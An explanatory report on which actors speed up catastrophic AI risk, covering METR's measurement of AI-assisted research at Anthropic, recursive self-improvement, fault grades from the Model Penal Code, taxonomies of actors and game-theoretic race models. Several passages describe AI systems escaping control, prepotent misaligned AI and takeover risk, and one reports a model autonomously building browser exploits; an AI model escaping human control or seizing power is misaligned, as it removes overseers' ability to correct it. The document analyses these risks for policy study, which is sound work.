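# Who speeds up catastrophic AI risk, and why

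## What it means to accelerate catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to mass death, an irreversible loss of human control, or human extinction. People accelerate this risk when they make a dangerous capability arrive sooner or increase its lead over the means of making it safe. A few people do this deliberately, but many more do it while pursuing profit, national security, prestige or even safety.

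Researchers define "catastrophic" differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for harms that reach about a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery, and they call irrecoverable harms existential. A wider sense that covers both suits this report, because much the same conduct affects the likelihood of both. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, trace the danger to people who deliberately use AI to do harm and to three sources that don't require anyone to intend harm: competition that pushes companies and armies into unsafe use, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control.

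Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. This can happen even if the system has no malice. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe systems that push a badly chosen objective to an extreme, or whose goals drift as their surroundings change. Frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, are best placed to build such a system. (A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude.) In late 2026, the obvious American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

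Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains why this worries people. When a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its current model, the next model arrives sooner. That model takes on more of the work, so the one after it arrives even sooner. Each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

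The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, from November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

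That estimate is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to passages reproduced by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure also falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. The AI also sped up the work mainly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported METR's caution that the AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

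### How capable the systems are in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An experiment described in the same issue is more informative than the score. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, search for ways to attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Working offline and without human input, it built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The attacks let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*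 reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted security model, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Companies also have more capable models than the ones they release. Rodriguez notes that the data Anthropic showed METR included three internal models better than any then available to the public.

### What goes into a frontier model

Building a frontier model requires chips, money, researchers, data and legal permission. The people and organizations that provide these can often do so sooner or in greater quantity, so those who speed up AI include many others besides the companies that train it.

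Chips are the easiest to count. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in those chips between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Smugglers also supply chips. Trade data suggest that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

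Money comes from investors, lenders and customers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic's stock offering, planned for November 2026, could be the largest ever. Researchers are scarcer than money. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research suggests that the people behind the biggest innovations may number only in the double digits, and Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure such people from rivals. If Davidson is roughly right, one person's choice of employer can matter. But according to METR's findings, a developer's existing models now do part of the researchers' work, so a company that is ahead can supply some of that labor itself.

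Data come from publishers, websites and users, and from contractors who write tasks for models to practise on. METR saw no sign that a data shortage would stop Anthropic's progress over the following year, but it was not confident in its assessment of the bottlenecks. Legal permission is an unusual input because a government can supply it by doing nothing. If companies don't need a licence to train a model, they don't have to wait for one. KSL noted that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

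### Faster capability and greater risk

Supplying any of these inputs faster will tend to speed up AI, but whether that raises the risk depends on the order in which advances arrive. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic model a year early benefits, and a laboratory that gets a better method of detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems may make everyone safer.

Suppose a dangerous capability, such as a model that could guide an amateur through making a lethal virus, arrives on date C, and adequate safeguards are ready by date S. These safeguards might include filters that hold up against determined users and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. If S is later than C, the world is exposed for the period S − C. If someone's action brings the capability forward by c months and the safeguards forward by s months, the exposed period changes by c − s months, growing if c is larger than s and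 shrinking if s is larger.

Suppose the capability would have arrived in January 2030 and the safeguards in July 2030, leaving the world exposed for six months. A company then publishes a training method that brings the capability forward six months, to July 2029. Safety researchers can use the method too, so the safeguards come forward two months, to May 2030. The company can truthfully say that it helped safety research, but it has also lengthened the exposure from six months to ten.

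The same step does damage even when safeguards were on course to come first. If they had been due in January 2029, a year before the capability, the step would have cut the margin from twelve months to eight. Nobody would be exposed if those dates held, but nobody knows the dates, and a shorter margin leaves less room for the safeguards to arrive late or the capability to arrive early.

The hard part is estimating s. Developers who say they build AI for the sake of safety generally argue that s is large, because some safety work can only be done on a powerful model, and a powerful model can do some of that work itself. But many safeguards, such as passing a law or building a factory for protective equipment, don't happen faster just because a model has improved. For these, s is close to zero, and almost every month by which the capability comes forward is a month of lost preparation. This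 is also why recursive self-improvement is especially important to the argument. Davidson told Transformer that it is most important to go slowly during the period when the most extreme risks emerge, and a self-accelerating research process would shorten that period.

The sum leaves out factors such as how many people have the capability during the exposed months and what they want to do with it. It helps us ask the right question about a given act, but answering that question usually requires judgement.

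### How much one actor changes

If a person or company takes a step that widens the exposed period, their share of that widening is usually measured by their counterfactual contribution, which is how much later the same thing would have happened without them.

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released several models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that the OpenAI model matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. By the crudest count, if Anthropic had never released Fable 5.2, the public would have waited eight days for a model about as capable.

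Eight days is surely too low an estimate of what Anthropic contributes. It assumes OpenAI's release date is fixed, but rivals hurry because of each other. It also counts the effect of only one product and omits everything else the company has done, including training researchers, publishing techniques, and persuading investors that such a business could make money. A proper estimate would require working out what the industry would be like without Anthropic, and no one can do that with much precision.

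Better data would not solve a second difficulty. OpenAI could make the same argument about its own model, and so could Google. Removing any one of the three delays progress only a little, but removing all three might delay it by years, so the individual contributions do not add up to the joint one. The measure can help show whether it would help if one company alone stopped. It is a poor way to divide blame, because a large enough group of near-identical competitors could have an enormous joint effect even though each one's part looked negligible. An actor's size is also a poor guide to its effect. A modest supplier of something that no one else can make may change the timing more than a much larger company with two close rivals.

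### Four grades of fault

Two people who each bring the same capability forward by six months can deserve very different judgements, depending on what they wanted and what they knew. The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a pattern for legislatures writing criminal law. It has no legal force of its own, but many legislatures adopted it in whole or in part, as Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains. The code ranks four states of mind from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

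A person acts purposely if they are trying to cause the harm, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow, whether or not they want it. The teaching site LawShelf illustrates the difference with the example of Wilma, whose bomb kills a hundred people on an aeroplane. She killed two of them purposely, because she wanted them dead. She killed the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she knew they would die but had no wish to kill them. The next level down is recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence means failing to notice such a risk when a careful person would have noticed it.

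The scale of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence is used here for moral judgement, not to accuse anyone of a crime. Purpose applies to the rare person who wants humanity gone. Knowledge requires near-certainty that catastrophe will follow, and developers who warn of catastrophe normally say only that there is a chance of it. Most of the serious argument about AI companies is therefore about recklessness and negligence.

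It is hard to accuse a developer of negligence when it discusses the danger in public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR's findings by writing that the speed of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase" (statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A company whose leaders write this is aware of the risk. If it goes ahead anyway, its conduct can't be described or excused as mere unawareness.

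But a company can know that AI may escape control and still overlook a badly configured test, which is how some of the security incidents of 2026 began. It can also misjudge how far AI development has progressed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration under way. A company that speaks openly about the risk could still be negligent on narrower matters like these, or could have made an honest mistake.

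Awareness of a risk doesn't prove recklessness either, because the risk must also be unjustified. A surgeon who knows that a patient may die on the table isn't reckless to operate if the operation is the patient's best chance. Under the code, whether a risk is justified depends on the nature and purpose of the person's conduct and the circumstances they knew about. Developers argue that the technology may cure diseases, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. McCandlish defended even the redactions in METR's report this way, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap and make the danger worse. These are claims about consequences, and some are much better than others. Developers also lack the consent that the surgeon had, because the public never agreed to the risk.

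### Doubts about the risk itself

All of this assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe, which some researchers doubt. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They write that some observers think fully automated AI research is on its way and could leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others see the use of AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

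METR's later measurements make the second view harder to hold in its strongest form but do not refute it. A doubling on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work. Part of the speed-up also has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique can speed up progress for a while without starting a runaway process. Even much faster research would not show that the resulting systems will escape control or kill anyone.

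Forecasts since METR's report have been alarming. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now speaks of a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz shares much of the worry but tells readers not to treat such predictions as certain and to be ready for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

If the doubters are right, AI companies would be speeding up a useful technology with ordinary hazards, not accelerating catastrophic risk. They would not be reckless, because there would be no substantial risk for them to disregard. If the doubters are wrong, a developer who sincerely shared their view was at worst negligent. Whether the developer was negligent depends on how much evidence a careful person would have needed to change their mind.

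## How commentators have classified the actors

The Model Penal Code grades people by what they wanted and knew when they acted. Writers on AI risk have instead sorted the same companies, governments and individuals by who they are, how much power they hold, or what they believe about the future. The choice of classification affects which policies people favor. Someone who thinks the danger lies with terrorists will want better policing, and someone who thinks it lies with a handful of companies will want to regulate those companies, even if the two agree on every fact about the technology.

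### Identity and intent

Most early writing on AI risk was about accidents, in which a well-meaning designer gives a powerful system the wrong goal. Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, asked who might build a malevolent system on purpose. They took the idea from computer security, where researchers publish attacks so defenders can prepare.

"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" lists eleven kinds of actor. Militaries might want cyber-weapons and robot soldiers, governments might want to control their people or bring down other governments, and corporations might want to destroy their competitors by illegal means. The list also includes individuals and small groups: villains who want to rule the world, hackers who want to steal information or wreck networks, criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame for them, doomsday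 cults, psychopaths who want a place in the history books, and depressed people who want an AI to kill them. More surprisingly, it ends with people who deny that AI is dangerous and ignore caution to prove it, and AI safety researchers who build a dangerous system to justify their funding and keep their jobs.

Pistono and Yampolskiy say that the list is far from complete. It also includes actors with very different intentions. A doomsday cult wants the catastrophe, but a company seeking a monopoly needs customers, and a person who denies the risk doesn't expect any harm. On the code's scale, the cult acts purposely, while the denier is negligent at worst.

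The same paper describes mistakes a designer might make through carelessness rather than malice, such as connecting an untested system to the internet, giving it unlimited personal data, setting it goals that nobody has checked, or putting it in charge of power stations and financial markets. A company could make all of these mistakes without matching any of the eleven descriptions.

An actor can also change over time. Pistono and Yampolskiy welcomed the newly founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit with more than $1 billion in pledges, as "a promising step in the right direction", but said it was too early to be sure. Ten years later, OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google to sell frontier models.

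Their remedy was a board of experts to review research proposals. They expected that anyone who wanted a malevolent AI would obstruct the board, by spreading doubt about the danger or persuading a small country to stay out of a treaty. But a company that sincerely thought the rules were foolish might lobby in much the same way, so we could not tell from the lobbying alone which kind of actor was behind it.

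### What the developer knew

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify routes to human extinction, several of which depend on the developer's state of mind. Their central worry is a "prepotent" AI, which would change the world at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop once it was deployed. They treat deploying such a system as the disaster itself if the system is also misaligned, meaning that its actions are incompatible with human survival.

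They give five ways this could happen. Several developers might produce the system between them without coordinating. A developer might not recognise that the system is unstoppable, or might recognise that but not see that it is misaligned. The system might get out against its developer's will, or somebody might deploy it voluntarily out of indifference, malice or confusion. They also identify four underlying social conditions that make matters worse: unsafe races between developers, machines displacing people from the economy, people losing the ability to manage without machines, and damage to public discussion of the danger.

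This classification is closer to the legal scale than a list of villains is. A developer that doesn't recognise the danger is negligent or has made an honest mistake, and one that deploys a system knowing it is lethal acts with knowledge or purpose. The hard case in between is a developer that thinks there is a 10% chance its system is misaligned and deploys it anyway. It recognises the danger but doesn't know that the system is misaligned. Indifference comes closest to describing this, but a developer could take such a gamble and still care a great deal about losing. If the gamble is unjustified, the natural word for it is recklessness, which has no clear place among the five routes.

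Critch returned to the problem with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale harms by accountability. They identified six types by asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people were acting as one, and whether they were acting deliberately. In the first type, many people's systems cause harm together and nobody in particular is responsible. In the second and third, a system's impact is either much larger or much worse than its makers expected. In the fourth, wilful indifference, the makers see that their pursuit of profit or influence will cause harm and allow it. In the last two, criminals or states deliberately use AI as a weapon.

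The first type in *TASRA* covers the joint effect of near-identical competitors, which is hard to fit into a scheme built around single culprits. However, a company could use that type as an excuse by saying that the whole group was responsible. The six types are also much easier to apply after the harm than before it. For example, nobody can say whether a system's effects were worse than its makers expected until it has done damage.

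### Power

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argued in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 BBC Future article, that motives matter less than power. CSER quotes his conclusion that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies have the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power".

Hardly anybody can create a catastrophic hazard alone. Someone who wanted to kill everyone with a virus would have to think of a method, make it work, avoid arrest and then spread the virus around the world. Each step takes skill, money and time, and most people would fail at one of them. A large institution can fund every step and may have legal protection while it works. A lone fanatic also cannot train a frontier model, because that requires too many chips, researchers and too much money. So most of the hazard comes from a few armed forces, fossil-fuel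 producers and technology companies. They do not want a disaster, but they keep the gains from taking the risk while everybody shares the losses. If this is right, the first three entries on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list deserve much more attention than the other eight.

The argument is strong for building AI but weaker for using it. Only a rich organisation can create a frontier model, but once a capable model is available for anyone to download, a person with very little money can use it, as Epoch AI's cheap attacks on Firefox showed. Power also doesn't explain why institutions act as they do. Google could have kept making a great deal of money from advertising without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, and several of its rivals were founded to build one before anyone knew how to make money from it.

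### Ideology and role

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered an explanation in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They traced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task, to a bundle of seven ideologies that they named TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance the human body and mind
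- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of it
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to overtake human intelligence and transform the world
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to reasoning better
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

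Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* presents Microsoft and Google's desire for profit as only part of the explanation, and the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies as the rest. It also treats "doomers", who fear AGI, and accelerationists, who want it as soon as possible, as two schools within one worldview.

*Timeline of the AGI Movement*, from the Buddhism and AI Initiative, supports some of this. It traces the idea of AGI from science fiction to a few mailing lists in the 1990s. Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known opponents of building AGI, both belonged to an extropian list. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took part in another list, which Yudkowsky had started.

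But a shared origin is weak evidence of a shared motive, because people who build AGI and people who want to ban it came from the same few mailing lists. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular account of the paper, adds that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to these ideas. This caveat is fair to those people, but it also makes the theory hard to test, since an engineer who has never heard of cosmism is not evidence for or against the theory.

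In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and colleagues tell a history similar to Gebru and Torres's, but they do so because they think AGI is coming soon and could wipe out humanity, whereas Gebru and Torres tend to regard it as a fantasy that serves commercial ends. Leahy and his colleagues blame "well-resourced, ideologically motivated individuals" for starting the race, and say that Big Tech now backs these individuals and governments soon will.

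Their fuller account has five groups. Utopists want to build AGI to bring about the future they favour. Big Tech companies pay for the work and gradually absorb it. Accelerationists want technology to advance without restraint, zealots think that AI ought to succeed humanity, and opportunists are drawn by the money and the excitement. This account adds a division of labour to TESCREAL, which suggests how a belief that a few dozen people held in the 1990s came to attract hundreds of billions of dollars. The categories overlap, though, because "Big Tech" describes a company's position and "utopist" describes a belief, so one person can easily be both.

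Two other schemes classify participants in the public debate. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, suggest telling the camps apart by their vocabulary. Doomsayers talk about safety and extinction, and include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's systems. Reformers talk about ethics and integrity, and care about existing harms such as racist policing, biased screening of job applicants and traumatic, badly paid work for contractors in Kenya. Warriors talk about terrorists and losing to China. Schneier and Sanders think some warriors are sincere and others are after money.

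Schneier and Sanders note that many doomsayers are still developing AI as fast as they can, and take this as a sign that a pause is unrealistic. It could equally mean that people's stated fears don't decide what they do at work. If so, classifying actors by their stated fears will be a poor guide to who is speeding up the risk.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, also find three groups and take one founding text from each:

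- For those who warn of extinction, they read *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky founded.
- For accelerationists, they read the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen.
- For critical scholars, who resemble Schneier and Sanders's reformers, they read the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

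Oldenburg and Papyshev compare what each text says about the future, who wins and loses, the role of science, and how much choice people still have. On the last point, MIRI expects extinction unless governments agree on a way to switch off AI development. Andreessen expects abundance as long as nobody interferes with the market. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing injustice unless communities organise against it. All three describe a future that is more or less settled unless people adopt their remedy, though they agree on very little else. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that this leads governments to consider too few policies, although they don't claim to know how such ideas reach policymakers.

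These commentators leave a full taxonomy to later research. They represent each group with a single text, which leaves some actors without a group. For example, a company that shares MIRI's fear but trains frontier models anyway doesn't fit with MIRI, which wants development to stop, or with Andreessen or DAIR.

### One company, four answers

Suppose a company trains frontier AI models, asks the government to help it stay ahead of China, and has leaders who have said in public that AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI both roughly fit this description, so it is worth examining how the other schemes would classify such a company.

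| Scheme | Where the company goes | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pistono and Yampolskiy | Nowhere, unless it breaks the law to gain a monopoly | People who cause harm while trying to prevent it |
| Critch and Krueger | Unrecognised misalignment if it wrongly believes its model is safe, voluntary deployment if it knows better | A company that thinks its model is probably safe and isn't sure |
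| Schneier and Sanders | With the doomsayers for its warnings and the warriors for its lobbying | Which of the two concerns decides what it builds |
| Gebru and Torres | Inside the TESCREAL bundle, beside people who want no limits at all | The dispute within the bundle over how fast to go |

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the company's warning. Pistono and Yampolskiy would classify the company the same way with or without it. Schneier and Sanders would use it to decide which faction the company belongs to. Gebru and Torres see it as a symptom of the belief system they blame, which includes fear of a godlike machine. Under Critch and Krueger's scheme, the warning counts against the company because it makes a later claim of ignorance hard to believe. The same warning can therefore make a company look better, worse or no different before anyone has examined what it built.

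Commentators also classify real people in conflicting ways. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Schneier and Sanders put him among the warriors, arguing that the regulations he was asking for would protect big companies from start-ups. In November OpenAI's board dismissed him and then took him back within a week. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* recounts that the press explained this as a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow down, and accelerationists. In that story Altman was an accelerationist. These classifications differ because each observer was looking at a different part of his conduct; he can't have changed his mind that often in one year.

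Hardly any of the schemes has a category for chip manufacturers, lenders or large customers, although any of these can bring a capability forward by months. Kemp's scheme would cover the biggest of them, and the Big Tech and opportunist groups in *The Compendium* would cover a few more. None of the schemes measures how much difference an actor makes, so a zealot with a blog gets the same label as a zealot who runs a laboratory. Two of the schemes include reformers and critical scholars, who do not speed anything up. This is because those schemes classify people who argue about AI, and these are often not the people who build it.

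### Objections to labelling

Many of these names, such as "doomsayers", "warriors" and "zealots", came from opponents. Schneier and Sanders say openly that they agree with the reformers, the only one of their three groups with a flattering name. Leahy and colleagues write that humanity must oppose the ideology they describe, and one of them told a reader that the adversarial tone of their prologue was "an explicit choice". Gebru runs an institute that belongs to one of the camps in Oldenburg and Papyshev's study, so she is also taking part in the debate when she classifies the others. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether that label is informative at all.

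A hostile critic can still be right, and may notice things that a company's supporters prefer to ignore. The names people choose for themselves are no more neutral than the ones their opponents give them. A word like "zealot" both describes a belief and condemns it, so a reader who accepts the description also accepts the condemnation without hearing the argument for it.

Sorting people into camps can also determine who is heard. Henry Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, first published in *The Economist*, describes the quarrel between accelerationists and doomers as a religious schism that takes up attention. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, the main event was about existential risk and AI's great promise, while other questions went to a side event called the "AI Fringe".

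A more basic objection is that motives can't be observed. In a 2024 essay about the good that AI might do, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he disliked leaders who behave "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) reads this as a manoeuvre in which Amodei exempts himself from the criticism and then does what he has just criticised, in an essay that addresses humanity and foresees a transformed civilisation. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, uses the word "prophets" for technology leaders who claim that only they can keep people safe. Amodei's essay is consistent with his being a prophet who doesn't know it, a salesman, or a man who thinks the future will be very good and would rather not sound like a preacher.

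What a person said before there was money in AI is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say while raising funds. Altman wrote about the danger of superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, when it had no product to advertise. *Timeline of the AGI Movement* makes a similar point about the whole movement. It leaves open whether today's leaders believe what they say, but argues that an idea from such an obscure subculture probably didn't begin as a cover for seeking profit or power.

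Statements go out of date, however. According to *A guide to the AI tribes*, Yudkowsky was a technological optimist in about 1998, on a mailing list whose members wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He now wants to stop its development. Better evidence comes from choices where belief and interest conflict, such as whether a company delays the profitable release of a model it says it fears.

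Even if we knew exactly what each person in an organisation wanted, we would not know the organisation's motive. In June 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement on extinction that same year. Engineers below them may have liked the problems or the pay, and shareholders wanted a return. All of these people shaped Microsoft's decisions, and some would have chosen differently if they had decided alone.

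## How competition makes cautious developers hurry

Companies can end up in the same position as the people inside them. Competition may push each one to build AI faster, or with less care, than it would if its rivals held back. People who study AI call this pressure race dynamics, and it can lead several companies to do something none of them would have chosen. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a simple explanation.

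### Two companies and four outcomes

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to develop a powerful AI carefully or to hurry. The invented numbers below stand for how good each company thinks each outcome would be, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. The first company's number comes first.

| | Second company is careful | Second company hurries |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
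| First company hurries | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the second company is careful, the first gets 6 by being careful and 7 by hurrying. If the second company hurries, the first gets 3 by being careful and 5 by hurrying. The same is true in reverse, so each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. They both hurry and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

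Both companies could rank the outcomes this way without being greedy, and even while worrying a great deal about safety, if each thinks the world would be better off with itself in the lead than with its rival in the lead.

Now suppose that a company that hurries alone gets 5 instead of 7, perhaps because an accident would harm it more than it had thought. This makes the choice a coordination game with two equilibria. If both companies are careful, neither has a reason to change, because hurrying alone would now leave it worse off. If both are hurrying, neither has a reason to change either, because being careful alone would get it 3 instead of 5.

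The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If the first company thinks there is a probability q that its rival will be careful, being careful is worth 6q + 3(1 − q) on average, while hurrying is worth 5 whatever the rival does. Being careful is better only if q is more than two-thirds. A company that was 60% sure its rival would be careful would still hurry, even though both companies would prefer that neither hurried.

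### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, identifies what separates these two games. Its players are two countries, such as the United States and China, but the same reasoning applies to companies if the assumptions hold for them.

In the model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Being first is worth A, and being second is worth B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either hurries, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe from misuse, conflict or an AI that nobody controls.

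A country that hurries while its rival is careful therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller.

The table above follows from this model with A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1. The gain from hurrying alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is more than c. If c rises to 3, hurrying alone is worth only 5, and mutual care becomes stable.

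We can also use the model to work out how much trust is necessary. In the coordination game, a country should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful exceeds the gain divided by the cost. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 3, this threshold is again two-thirds. If the cost were 20, it would be only one-tenth. So a developer that thinks catastrophe would be far worse than coming second needs only a little trust in its rivals to justify slowing down.

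AI development takes years, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Care can then bring benefits before AGI arrives, for example if customers prefer reliable products. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual care is stable if it gives a country a payoff at least 0.11 higher per round than hurrying alone would. With a 50% chance, the payoff must be at least 1 higher. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, restraint gets harder to sustain as people come to think AGI is close.

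The countries can also agree to be careful, with each threatening to hurry forever if the other cheats. This works only if they can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize ways for rivals to verify each other's promises.

The paper assumes that both sides agree about the risks and rewards, but acknowledges that real countries may not. Companies certainly don't agree about them. Nadella, who was not at all worried about AGI arriving fast, would presumably give c a very different value than Amodei would.

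### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how careful to be, whereas RAND's players can only be careful or careless. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

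Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium these effects balance. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller, where n is the number of teams. With five teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

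The following percentages come from setting µ = 2 in their formulas, so capability can affect a team's score twice as much as safety can.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

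More teams and more hostility make the race more dangerous, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead gains little, on average, from cutting its safety level slightly, because the race may not be close. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. When every team's capability is public, the danger depends on the leader's margin, and the leader chooses less safety when the race is closer. If enmity is at its maximum and the leader is ahead by 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by abandoning safety altogether.

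Public information can, however, be safer than private information if capability (µ) matters little and the teams aren't very hostile (e). With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. But the danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

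Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also omits regulators and customers who would leave after a minor accident. But real developers are much closer to the public case than to the ignorant one, because they publish test scores. In November 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's best score within eight days.

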